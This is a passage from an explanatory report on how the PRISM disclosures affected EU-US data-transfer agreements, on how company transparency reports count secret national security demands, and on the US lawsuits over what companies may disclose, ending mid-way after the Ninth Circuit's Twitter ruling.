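### From Safe Harbour to the Data Privacy Framework

European law allows companies to send personal data outside the Union only if the data will be adequately protected there, or under a few special arrangements. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved Safe Harbour, a scheme that let American companies qualify by certifying that they followed its privacy principles. A company could depart from the principles to meet national security requirements. In November 2013 the Commission observed that every company in PRISM appeared to have certified, and that this made Safe Harbour "one of the conduits" through which American agencies reached European data. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, later recited this finding in *Schrems* (2015).

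On June 25, 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which served Europeans, from passing their data to servers in the United States. He cited Snowden's revelations as evidence that American law did not protect his data from the authorities. The Commissioner rejected the complaint, partly because the European Commission had already declared the protection adequate under the Safe Harbour scheme. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, whose judgment, *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2014), begins its account of the facts with Snowden's leak. The judge referred the question of Safe Harbour to the Court of Justice.

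On October 6, 2015 the Court of Justice declared the Safe Harbour decision invalid. It held that the European Commission had approved the scheme without establishing that American law limited the authorities' access to Europeans' data or gave Europeans a remedy in court. It did not try to determine how PRISM worked. More than 3,000 companies had certified under the scheme by 2013, and most of them had nothing to do with PRISM.

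Facebook then explained that it sent much of its data under standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the Commission has approved for transfers abroad. Schrems rewrote his complaint to attack those as well, and the Irish High Court held a hearing on American surveillance. The High Court's findings, which appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2020 judgment, describe PRISM accurately. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the Irish judge had relied heavily on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report. The mistaken stories about direct access to servers therefore did not affect the second ruling.

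In 2016, the Commission and the US government replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson at the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Court of Justice struck it down on July 16, 2020. It held that Section 702 did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson could not replace an independent court. It also gave companies no transition period (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020).

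The standard clauses remained valid, but a company using them had to check whether the destination country's law would let the recipient comply with them. A provider that received Section 702 directives could hardly guarantee that. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for continuing to send European users' data to the United States under the clauses. The fine was far larger than the known value of any contract that a company named on the PRISM slide lost because of the leaks.

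In July 2023 the Commission approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework. It rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022, which limited American surveillance and provided for a Data Protection Review Court, a body within the executive branch that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the agreement. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, it found the safeguards for the review court's judges sufficient and held that court review after bulk collection was enough.

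*Case C-703/25 P* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds for the appeal that Latombe filed on October 31, 2025. The first two concern the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, and whether the court, as a body the executive created, counts as a tribunal "established by law". The others concern the lack of prior approval for bulk collection and the president's power to add to its permitted purposes in secret. PRISM is now largely absent from the argument because officials use "bulk" only for collection that does not use a target's identifier, and PRISM collects data using such identifiers, called selectors.

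Events in Washington then gave the agreement's critics new arguments. In January 2025 the White House forced out the Democratic members of the Oversight Board. In March the president dismissed two Democrats from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the agreement, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks*. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC's independence. The next day Schrems's organisation, noyb, wrote to the European Commission, arguing that the ruling made every independent executive authority unconstitutional (*EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision*, 2026). A month later the chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings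 together the national regulators, also raised the judgment with the European Commission and urged it to review the agreement.

Others think the damage is limited. An opinion piece published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the ruling does not reach the Data Protection Review Court. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported from a conference in November that officials on both sides were confident. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the agreement and left the other ways of transferring data untouched. But Meta was fined for transfers under the standard clauses, which are one of those other ways, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. The General Court's judgment is also only partly reassuring because it assessed the agreement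 on the facts of 2023, as the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026) points out. At the time of the conference, the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems was preparing a new case.

### How large and how lasting

ITIF did not accept Forrester's lower estimate. Fortune (2015) reported that in June 2015 ITIF said the losses would "likely far exceed" the original $35 billion but gave no new total. Castro said he could not set an upper limit because he saw no end to the losses. American vendors were selling poorly abroad that year, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech vendors’ foreign revenues to decline in 2015* (2015), Forrester blamed a strong dollar and good foreign competitors. A European firm that dropped an American supplier in 2015 may therefore have done so because of price rather than surveillance.

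The evidence that the companies lost few sales is stronger than the evidence that the damage was brief. Forrester's estimate for the cloud was far below Castro's forecast, and Amazon's growth would be hard to explain if foreign customers had left in large numbers. American companies have also kept signing up to handle European data. The current agreement has more than 3,700 participants, compared with 3,246 in Safe Harbour in September 2013. It is harder to show that the damage was brief because no one can count the customers who never signed a contract, and the studies of searches and page views stop by August 2014. Penney's longest-running data suggest some lasting avoidance.

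The legal consequences have lasted. The European Court of Justice has struck down two EU-U.S. data-transfer agreements because American surveillance did not meet European standards of privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Companies have had to keep alternative arrangements ready in case the third is struck down too. Microsoft considers the risk serious enough that it has joined Latombe's case on the Commission's side, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США*).

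The conflict between Section 702 and European law dates from 2008, but the disclosure of PRISM gave Schrems the evidence to take it to court. The judges were assessing American law, so a company's own conduct could not help it. Yahoo had fought its directives at the risk of ruinous fines, but it lost Safe Harbour on the same day as Microsoft, the first company listed on the NSA's slide.

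## How a transparency report is built and what the law lets it say

The companies could not change the American law that the European judges objected to, but they could try to show customers how few accounts the government asked about. They already had a format for this in the transparency report, where a company regularly publishes how many government demands for user data it received and how it responded. Google had issued such reports for three years before the PRISM slides appeared, but its reports did not count the kind of demand the slides described.

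### Google's first counts

Google (2010) launched the first report in April 2010 as an online tool covering July to December 2009, and promised to update it every six months. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, presented the tool mainly as a measure against censorship, so it counted demands to remove content as well as demands for users' data. Brazil made the most demands for user data (3,663), followed by the United States (3,580), according to Marketplace (2010).

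The counts had large gaps. Google published how many removal demands it had refused, but not how often it handed over user data, because it had not yet found a useful way to present that. It also withheld the figure for any country with fewer than 30 demands in the half-year, as Help Net Security's *Google shines a light on government requests* noted, since a small number might endanger an investigation. Most importantly, the tool covered only criminal investigations, as AP's *Google discloses demands for censorship, user data* (2010) noted. The NSA's slide dates the start of PRISM collection from Google to January 2009. If that date is right, the NSA was collecting from Google throughout the company's first reporting period, and the figure of 3,580 included none of that collection.

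Google added detail to its reports over time. For the second half of 2012, it divided demands from American authorities into subpoenas, search warrants and others, as its director for law enforcement and information security told a Senate subcommittee (Salgado 2013, *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*). Other companies began publishing similar reports, including Microsoft, which released its first in March 2013 (Microsoft 2013).

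The same month, after long negotiations with the Justice Department, Google became the first internet company to publish figures on national security letters, the FBI's demands for subscriber records. It could give only ranges because the FBI and other agencies feared exact numbers might reveal something about investigations, according to Google's *Transparency Report* post. Google reported between 0 and 999 letters for each year since 2009, according to The Next Web's *Google now says how many National Security Letter requests it gets* (2013). In most years the letters covered 1,000 to 2,000 users, though the range for accounts sometimes rose to 2,000–2,999.

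The range for letters never changed, so a reader could not tell whether there were 50 letters a year or 900. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) still welcomed the figures for shedding "some limited light" on demands that recipients could not talk about at all.

### The merged totals of June 2013

Earlier in 2013, Google had asked to include FISA demands in its transparency report, but the Justice Department refused, saying a company could not even acknowledge receiving one. A week after the PRISM stories, the government partly relented. It let companies publish a total that included FISA demands, provided they combined them with all other demands from American authorities, including local police.

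Facebook reported between 9,000 and 10,000 demands for the second half of 2012, covering 18,000 to 19,000 accounts. *Facebook Releases Data, Including All National Security Requests* (Ullyot, 2013) gave examples of what the total included, such as requests from a sheriff looking for a missing child and an official investigating a terrorist threat. Ullyot, Facebook's general counsel, compared the figure with the site's 1.1 billion monthly users, which meant that at most about one account in 58,000 was involved. He hoped the data would put to rest "hyperbolic and false assertions" in the press. It was useful information for readers who had understood the news to mean that the NSA could browse Facebook at will.

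Microsoft reported 6,000 to 7,000 demands covering 31,000 to 32,000 accounts in one half-year. It said the government required it to merge police and national security demands, report only on that half-year, use bands of 1,000 and combine all its consumer services. It still could not confirm that it had received any FISA order. Apple and Yahoo accepted the same arrangement, according to NNSquad's *NSA Scandal*, a repost of a TIME story.

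Merging police and national security demands into one total hid what people wanted to know after the PRISM stories, how many accounts the government had obtained under FISA. Facebook's 18,000 to 19,000 accounts could have included a hundred such accounts or many thousands. According to the Office of the Deputy Attorney General (2014), companies in the summer of 2013 could publish either the merged total in bands of 1,000, or exact police figures and a band for national security letters, with nothing about FISA. If a company had published both for the same period, readers could have subtracted to find the FISA figure to within about a thousand, but the government's terms prevented that.

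Microsoft had already published its police figures for 2012, before these terms existed. Engadget's *Microsoft releases government data request stats* (2013) reported that Reuters used them to estimate the share of national security demands. The police figures covered 24,565 accounts for the whole year, or about 12,300 for half of it. Subtracting that from the combined half-year total of 31,000 to 32,000 leaves roughly 19,000 accounts, which suggests that national security demands accounted for about 60 percent of the total. The estimate assumes that police demands arrived evenly through the year.

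Later figures make the estimate look plausible, if somewhat high. In January 2014 the government settled a case with five companies and let them report FISA demands separately. Microsoft then disclosed that in the first half of 2013 it received fewer than 1,000 FISA orders for content, covering 15,000 to 15,999 accounts or other identifiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Publishes Data About Secret FISA Orders*. Google's figure for the second half of 2012 was 12,000 to 12,999 accounts, according to *Tech Companies Release Details On Surveillance Data*, from public radio station WILL.

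For the first half of 2013, Facebook's merged American total was 11,000 to 12,000 demands covering 20,000 to 21,000 users, according to *Facebook says governments in 74 countries have asked for user data* (Shaer, 2013). The separate figure for FISA content demands was fewer than 1,000, covering 5,000 to 5,999 users. So at most 9 percent of the demands accounted for between 24 and 30 percent of the users. Readers could not have worked this out from the merged total, and Facebook's general counsel later acknowledged its limits in *Facebook Releases New Data About National Security Requests* (Stretch, 2014).

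Google refused the arrangement and kept its existing format, which it said was more informative. Twitter took the same view, and Engadget's *Google, Twitter push to reveal number of national security related requests separately* (2013) carried statements from both. Google already published exact numbers for police demands and a separate range for national security letters, and the arrangement would have replaced both with one broad band. Salgado also argued that a merged band would only invite speculation about how much of it came from the intelligence agencies. Reuters's subtraction supports that point. But the merged totals gave an upper limit for FISA collection from each company's accounts, while Google's format at the time gave no information about FISA demands.

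### The parts of a report

A transparency report's headline figure is usually the number of requests. Each request is one legal demand, which may name one account or hundreds. In the merged totals for late 2012, Facebook's demands covered about two accounts each on average and Microsoft's about five. The gap between requests and accounts is much larger under Section 702, where one directive can cover many selectors. If Northmail, the fictional mail company, received one directive and then 500 selectors, it would count only one demand. The number of accounts or selectors is therefore a better guide to the scale of collection than the number of requests.

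The number of accounts can differ from the number of people affected, though. Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, noted that one person may have several accounts and that the company counts each of them. The figures also leave out people who write to a target. Northmail would count the shipping agent in Dubai but not the valve manufacturer in Ohio whose messages it hands over along with the agent's.

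Most reports also separate content from other data. Content is what users write or store, such as emails and photos. Non-content data, in Microsoft's definition, includes a user's name, email address, country and gender, as well as records its systems generate, such as IP addresses. This division partly reflects the kind of legal demand. Google, for example, requires a search warrant before it gives police the contents of an account.

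Police sometimes ask for data without a legal order because someone's life is at risk. American law permits but does not require a company to hand over data if it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury. Companies commonly count these emergency requests separately because the company decides whether to disclose.

The percentage of requests that a company complied with is the easiest figure to misread. Facebook supplied "some" data in response to 79 percent of American demands in the first half of 2013. That percentage includes cases where Facebook gave everything and cases where it gave much less than the government asked for. A high percentage could mean that the company resists too little, or that the police send well-founded demands to a company known for rejecting bad ones.

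No such percentage exists for national security demands. The law lets a company report how many demands it had to comply with, but has no category for those it challenged or persuaded the government to narrow. A company that fought its directives in court and lost, as Yahoo did, would publish the same band as one that received the same number and complied the same day.

Companies also describe when they tell users about a demand. Google said it notifies users when appropriate so they can contact the agency or consult a lawyer. A nondisclosure requirement prevents this for most national security demands, so a customer can usually see only the company's total.

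The figures in one report may cover different dates. Microsoft's *When transparency alone isn’t enough*, a post introducing its figures for the second half of 2014, explained that the police demands and national security letters came from that half-year, while the FISA orders came from the first half of 2014. Adding them together would not give a total for either half-year.

### The four formats in the law

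The 2014 terms were a government policy that officials could have withdrawn. The *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* made an expanded version law, now section 1874 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. It applies to any recipient of a gagged FISA order, directive or national security letter, whether a telephone carrier or an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The recipient chooses one of four reporting formats.

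| Format | Frequency | What the company reports | Period and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands of 1,000, from 0–999 | Twice a year | Separate bands for national security letters, FISA demands for content and FISA orders for non-content data, with the number of selectors for each. Non-content selectors appear by legal authority. | Letters: the previous 180 days. FISA: a 180-day period that ended at least 180 days before publication. A first demand for a new service: a 540-day wait. |
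| Bands of 500, from 0–499 | Twice a year | The same categories, without the division by legal authority | The same |
| Bands of 250, from 0–249 | Twice a year | One band for all national security demands together and one for all their selectors | The previous 180 days |
| Bands of 100, from 0–99 | Once a year | The same two bands | A one-year period that ended at least a year before publication |

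A company that reports in narrower bands must combine more types of demand, and if it uses the narrowest bands it must also wait a year to publish. No format shows PRISM demands separately. Even in bands of 500, a company counts its Section 702 directives together with traditional FISA orders for content, so a customer abroad who sees a band of 5,000–5,499 selectors cannot tell how many of them a judge reviewed individually.

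The 540-day wait applies when a company receives its first order or directive for a platform, product or service, but not for an improved version of an existing public one. The 2014 terms set the wait at two years, on the grounds that publishing sooner would reveal that the agencies had begun collecting from the service. If Northmail launches voice calls and receives its first directive for them on March 1, 2025, it may not include that directive in a report in bands of 1,000 or 500 until August 23, 2026.

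Northmail's published band can be too low as a result. If it has 480 selectors for email and 300 for the new voice service, it publishes 0–499 for content, although the true number is 780. Congress did not write this exclusion into the other two formats. In bands of 250, Northmail would report 750–999, but readers could not tell that any of the selectors were for voice calls, or even that they came from FISA demands. That may be why Congress saw no need for a special delay there.

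The last part of the section allows the government and a company to agree on a different "time, form, or manner" of publication. Officials can therefore permit more detail in a particular case, but they don't have to. If they refuse, the company must keep to the four formats or go to court.

Section 1874 did not expire with Section 702 in June 2026. It is in Title VI of FISA, and the repeal covered Title VII, which contains Sections 702 to 705, according to the Congressional Research Service. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) also reported that the lapse did not affect the rest of FISA. Companies must still keep their existing directives secret but may still count them in their reports.

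If Congress lets the collection end in March 2027, the first full half-year without directives would be July to December 2027. A company that reports by calendar half-years in bands of 1,000 or 500 could not publish its FISA figures for that period before late June 2028.

### What a band hides and what it shows

Reporting in bands shows a change only when a number crosses a boundary. Suppose Northmail chooses bands of 250. It receives 40 national security demands from January to June and 240 from July to December, each for one account. Demands have grown sixfold, but Northmail publishes 0–249 both times, for demands and for selectors. If it received 250 demands in the following half-year, only ten more, it would publish 250–499, and the change might look dramatic.

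The other formats would not help Northmail's customers much. In bands of 500 or 1,000, every category would stay in the lowest band. In bands of 100, Northmail would add the two half-years and report 200–299 for the year. If it had reported 0–99 the year before, customers would see an increase, but at least a year after it happened.

A company that received no demands in the half-year also publishes 0–249. The appeals court's opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023) describes a company that has received four FISA orders and no national security letters. If it uses bands of 500, it must report 0–499 letters, because the lowest band always includes zero and the company may not say "none". The section applies only to companies already under a nondisclosure requirement, so a company that has never received a secret demand may say so. Once it has received one, it can publish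 only the band unless the government agrees otherwise.

Fixed-width bands are more informative for companies that receive many demands. When Microsoft reported 15,000 to 15,999 accounts, readers knew the true number to within about 7 percent and would have noticed a rise of 2,000. For a small provider with 40 affected accounts, a band of 0 to 249 allows for anything from no surveillance to about six times the actual amount.

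A small provider's report is most useful to customers as an upper limit on how many accounts the government targeted. If Northmail has 10 million accounts and reports 0–249 selectors for a half-year, the government targeted at most 249 accounts in that period, assuming one selector per account.

249 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.00249 percent, or about 1 account in 40,000

If Northmail had chosen bands of 500 and reported the lowest one in every category, there would have been at most 499 selectors each for national security letters, content and non-content data. The total would be at most 1,497, or about 1 account in 6,700, excluding any new service still within its 540-day reporting delay.

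Even the looser limit rules out the bulk collection that many people feared in 2013. Smith made this argument for Microsoft in February 2014, noting that the accounts affected barely reached the tens of thousands among hundreds of millions of customers. That year the FBI objected to Twitter expressing its own numbers as fractions or percentages, although anyone can calculate a range of percentages from a published band and a user count. The FBI would, however, let Twitter say that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users were affected.

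But the average customer's risk is a poor guide to a particular customer's. If 1 million of Northmail's 10 million accounts belong to foreigners abroad, the only people the government can target under Section 702, then at most 249 of them, or about 1 in 4,000, were targeted, and a diplomat or an arms dealer faces a much higher risk than a student. The limit also doesn't cover the people who write to the targets. If each of the 249 targeted accounts had exchanged messages with 100 other Northmail customers, with no overlap, the government would hold messages from another 24,900 accounts, or about 1 in 400 of all Northmail accounts, and Northmail would still publish 0–249.

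## The lawsuits over what companies may disclose

In June 2013 Google asked the FISA Court for permission to publish the number of FISA demands it received, having refused to combine them with police requests in a single figure. Four other companies filed similar motions. All five settled with the government in January 2014, before any judge had ruled, and the settlement set the first reporting bands. Twitter, which was not part of the settlement, spent most of the next ten years trying to win the right to publish more than it allowed, but lost its case.

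### The motions of 2013

In its first request, a motion filed on June 18, Google asked to publish the total number of FISA demands it received and the total number of accounts they covered, both in ranges of 1,000 starting at zero. It promised not to reveal which parts of FISA the government had used. Microsoft filed its own motion the next day.

The court extended the government's deadline six times for negotiations, which failed. Meanwhile, on August 29, the Director of National Intelligence announced that he would publish yearly national totals for each kind of demand, including Section 702 directives. Google (2013) then amended its motion, seeking to publish figures in the same categories for the demands it received, and Microsoft (2013) amended its motion the same day. Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn joined them that month, and LinkedIn (2013) also sought to publish figures for each provision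 of FISA. Apple, Dropbox, civil liberties groups and news organizations filed supporting briefs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *In re Motion for Declaratory Judgment of a First Amendment Right*.

The companies made two main arguments. First, FISA requires a company to help in a way that protects "the secrecy of the acquisition," which they read as protecting particular targets, and publishing a total would not identify any target. Second, they argued that the First Amendment protected their right to publish the figures. An order that forbids speech before it happens is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Google added that the government could hardly call secrecy essential when it had just promised to publish national numbers itself.

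The Justice Department replied on September 30 in its *Response of the United States to Motions for Declaratory Judgment* (2013). The FBI had classified the companies' figures as Secret, and the department asked the court to defer to that judgment. It said exact figures would help adversaries work out which companies the government collected from, when it gained the ability to collect from a new service, and which services it did not watch. It argued that the merged totals already allowed gave adversaries no such "roadmap". It also warned that if five leading companies published exact figures, others would follow, and adversaries could soon piece together FISA surveillance across the whole industry.

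The department also rejected the companies' reading of FISA. If the law protected only the identity of targets, it said, a company could reveal what type of people the government was watching and roughly where they lived. The department also argued that the FISA Court had no power to rule on the separate, personal nondisclosure agreements signed by company employees who handle classified orders. Even if the companies had won, the few employees who knew the numbers might still have been barred from disclosing them.

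In a footnote, the Justice Department disputed that the companies needed to publish the figures. It said they had already denied giving direct access, and that insiders at Google and Facebook had told Reuters they felt little if any effect on business. Google had told the court that its business and reputation were suffering. Later sales figures support the government on business, though reputation is harder to measure. The department's position on the usefulness of the numbers was weaker, because the same footnote cited Facebook's merged total as evidence that the government had asked about only a tiny fraction of accounts.

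The companies could not properly answer the argument about harm, because the department had blacked out most of the pages that explained it. It refused to show them even to company lawyers with Top Secret clearances. It also rejected every alternative the companies offered, such as temporary clearances or a neutral adviser who would read the full text and argue on their behalf. In November 2013, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed their *Motion to Strike the Government's Ex Parte Response*, asking the court to disregard the blacked-out parts. They pointed out that they already knew the secret numbers and even the names of the targets. The government was withholding only its reasons for keeping the numbers secret.

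The two sides settled before the court ruled on that motion. On January 27, 2014, ten days after President Obama called for more openness in a speech on surveillance, the Director of National Intelligence declassified the figures to the extent the settlement allowed.

| | FISA figures a company could publish |
|---|---|
| Government's terms, summer 2013 | None, except inside a total with police demands, in bands of 1,000 |
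| Google's motion, June 2013 | One total, in bands of 1,000 |
| Amended motions, September 2013 | A number for each FISA authority |
| Settlement, January 2014 | Separate totals for content and non-content demands in bands of 1,000, or one total that includes national security letters in bands of 250 |

Google thus won slightly more detail than it had first asked for, though it had to delay publishing the FISA figures. Technology companies and privacy advocates praised the deal (Holland, 2014, *Gov't, Internet companies reach deal on disclosure*, AP). But EFF noted that the deal did not let a company that had received no national security letters say so.

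The settlement also casts some doubt on the government's claims about harm. In September the department told the court that revealing FISA data company by company would seriously damage national security, but four months later the government allowed companies to do so in bands. Bands hide more than the exact figures the companies were requesting in September, but the government had also refused Google's June request to report in bands.

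The companies withdrew their motions but kept the right to sue again, and the FISA Court never decided whether the First Amendment protected the figures. The Justice Department's *Notice* (2014) to the court nonetheless stated the government's view that the terms bound the five companies and "other similarly situated companies."

### Gag orders on single demands

Since 2004, other courts had been considering the narrower question of whether someone who receives a single national security letter may reveal it. The original law on these letters barred recipients from ever telling anyone. In *Doe v. Ashcroft*, a case brought by the owner of a small internet company, a federal judge in New York found that the gag violated the First Amendment because it applied "in every case, to every person, in perpetuity". A second court ruled similarly in *Doe v. Gonzales*. In 2006 Congress allowed recipients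 to challenge a letter or its gag in court and made clear that they could consult a lawyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*.

The secrecy mattered because the FBI was using national security letters heavily and sometimes improperly, and many of the companies that received them could not have complained in public. The FBI's requests rose from 8,500 in 2000 to 47,000 in 2005. The Justice Department's Inspector General found that the FBI had broken the statutes governing the letters and that 60 percent of the files he examined showed violations of the FBI's own policies.

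In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York went further, in *Doe v. Mukasey*. It relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court had required three safeguards against censors:

- A censor can stop the speech before a court has reviewed the matter only for a short, fixed period.
- The speaker must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
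- The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

The New York court held that gags on national security letters needed these safeguards too. It said a bare assertion of harm would not justify a gag. But it added that a reasonable likelihood of harm connected to terrorism or foreign spying would "virtually always" outweigh the recipient's interest in speaking, so recipients still had little chance of winning.

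Congress rewrote the rules again in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the same law that set the four reporting formats. A recipient who objects to a gag now only has to notify the government, which must then ask a court to uphold it. A senior FBI official can impose a gag only by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations.

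In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the revised law in *In re National Security Letter*. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, because the law restricts speech on a particular subject by forbidding recipients to discuss the letter. Under this test, the government must show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive rule would work as well. The judges found the law narrowly tailored because the FBI had to assess each recipient separately and the government had to show in court that the gag was still necessary. They did not decide whether *Freedman* applied, because they thought the 2015 law already provided its safeguards.

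The *Brief of Microsoft, Google, Apple, and Facebook as Amici Curiae* supported the unnamed party suing the Attorney General in a later Ninth Circuit appeal over a national security letter.

Microsoft had sued in April 2016 over secrecy orders in criminal investigations. A 1986 law lets a judge forbid a provider from telling a customer about a warrant or subpoena for as long as the judge thinks appropriate. Microsoft told a federal court in Seattle that it had received nearly 2,600 such orders in 18 months, about two-thirds of them with no end date. It argued that the orders violated its own right to speak and its customers' Fourth Amendment right to know that the government had searched their data.

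In February 2017 the judge let Microsoft's free speech claim proceed but dismissed its Fourth Amendment claim, because the company could not sue over its customers' rights. That October the Justice Department told prosecutors to request secrecy only when the facts of a case called for it, and ordinarily for no more than a year. Microsoft then dropped the suit. The change gave customers a much better chance of eventually learning about a search, but it was a department policy that a later administration could withdraw, and it did not cover FISA orders or national security letters.

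### Twitter's draft report

On April 1, 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft transparency report covering the second half of 2013 and asked which parts it could not lawfully publish. The draft went beyond the January settlement. Twitter wanted to give the exact number of national security letters and FISA orders it had received, overall and for each kind of FISA order, including "zero" where that was true. It also proposed narrower ranges, with separate figures in ranges of 100, starting with 1–99, and a combined figure in ranges of 25, starting with 1–24. It planned to compare its numbers with those of the five companies that had settled.

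Starting the ranges at one mattered as much as making them narrower. A company that reports 1–24 demands reveals that it received at least one, which it can't do with the government's lowest band because that band includes zero.

The FBI answered more than five months later, on September 9. It told Twitter that the figures were classified and went beyond what the government had let other companies report, but that Twitter could describe the share of affected users in words. Twitter sued in October, objecting in its complaint that the FBI was applying terms from a settlement between the government and five other companies.

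The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California. The government asked her to rule in its favor without a trial and submitted two statements from a senior FBI official, one public and one classified. She refused because the statements did not show that the restrictions were narrowly tailored to Twitter's report. She also suggested that the government's procedure fell short of what *Freedman* requires, and she ordered the government to start clearing two of Twitter's outside lawyers to see classified material. The government completed a favorable background check on Lee Rubin, the lead lawyer, but still refused to show him the classified statement. The FBI said that helping a private company sue the government served no governmental function.

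The government then submitted another classified statement, from a different FBI official. In June 2019 Gonzalez Rogers wrote that it explained the danger "in far greater detail" than before, and told the parties that she might change her ruling. After a third round of statements, she ruled for the government in April 2020, finding that disclosing even totals several years old could cause grave harm. Twitter's lawyers had never seen the evidence that changed her mind, so they could not dispute it.

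Twitter appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and all three judges ruled against it on March 6, 2023. The government had asked for a test easier to meet than strict scrutiny, and Twitter for a harder one based on the Supreme Court's 1971 decision to let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The court applied strict scrutiny because it considered itself bound by its 2017 ruling on national security letters. Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest, so the main question was whether the FBI had blacked out more of the report than it needed to.

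The most important public evidence was a statement by Jay Tabb, another FBI official, who argued that exact figures would be "a roadmap to the existence or extent of Government surveillance" at Twitter. He said changes over time would reveal whether the FBI was taking more interest in the platform. Separate figures for content would show what kind of information the FBI was collecting, and a figure for each type of order might give clues about its technical abilities and the location of its targets.

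Suppose an arms buyer is choosing between Northmail and a smaller rival. Both report FISA content demands in bands of 500, and both publish 0–499. If exact numbers showed 40 demands for Northmail and none for the rival, the buyer would have a good reason to pick the rival. If the rival's figure later rose to three, the buyer would know to leave.

The argument is weaker for the largest companies. Microsoft's published band already started at 15,000 accounts, so no careful spy would have thought its email safe. An exact figure would have let readers track small changes, but they could have learned little from those about the risk to any one account.

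Tabb answered that if Twitter won, other providers would "almost certainly" want to publish the same details. Adversaries could then compare services across the industry, including the small ones, where a reported zero is most useful to them. Twitter objected that the First Amendment entitled it to an assessment of its own report. The judges replied that the FBI had made one and could also consider the effect of other companies publishing the same details. Such a case is therefore very hard to win, because a company must show that its figures would be harmless even if every other provider published theirs.

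The judges relied on the secret evidence to different degrees. Judge Daniel Bress, joined by Judge Carlos Bea, wrote that their conclusion on narrow tailoring depended "principally" on the classified statements. They could not describe those statements, so readers have to take their reasoning largely on trust. Judge Lawrence VanDyke thought Tabb's public statement was enough, given how much weight courts must give the government's factual judgments about national security.

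### *Freedman* and the grand jury witness

Twitter also argued that the government had restricted its report without the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The Ninth Circuit had avoided deciding in 2017 whether those safeguards applied, but now it had to, because Congress had not given companies that want to publish totals the easy route to court that it gave recipients of a single letter. The court held that the safeguards did not apply. Unlike people who need a film board's permission to show works they made or acquired themselves, Twitter was, according to the court, "restrained only in speaking about information it received from the government."

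The judges took this distinction mainly from *Butterworth v. Smith*, a 1990 Supreme Court case. Smith, a reporter in Florida, had testified before a grand jury, a panel that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. State law barred witnesses from ever revealing their testimony. The Supreme Court held that Florida could not silence Smith about his own testimony once the grand jury's term had ended, because he had known those facts and been free to discuss them before he was called as a witness. But the Court left in place the law's ban on revealing what another witness had said. A witness learns that only by taking part in the proceedings, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was in a way "information of the State's own creation".

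An earlier Supreme Court case, *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), supported the same conclusion. The Court let a judge forbid a newspaper to publish information obtained from its opponent in a lawsuit, because the newspaper had it only through court rules that required the opponent to hand it over.

Under this distinction, Northmail's own knowledge includes how many customers it has, how it encrypts their mail, and what its engineers notice when someone attacks its servers. This remains Northmail's own knowledge even if the company later shares it with the FBI, which matters to AI developers who give agencies the results of their own tests. Northmail can count the directives it has received only because the government sent them, so that number is not its own knowledge in the same sense.

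In *Doe v. Mukasey*, the New York appeals court had rejected the comparison with grand juries because a grand jury is secret by nature, whereas a national security letter may or may not need to be. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because courts had long upheld confidentiality rules for information from the government without requiring *Freedman* procedures. The two rulings do not directly conflict, since the New York case concerned individual letters under the law before 2015.

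The Ninth Circuit added that Twitter had received much of the protection *Freedman* would have given it anyway. The FBI had met with Twitter before deciding, Twitter had sued within weeks of the refusal, and the government had carried the burden of proof. This argument is less convincing on speed, because almost nine years passed between the draft and the appeals court's ruling. The court attributed the delay to several rounds of classified statements, but some of those rounds were necessary only because Gonzalez Rogers had found the government's first attempt inadequate. *Freedman* was meant to prevent a censor from winning by delay, and by 2023 few customers probably still cared how many orders Twitter had received in 2013.

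### The case against the ruling

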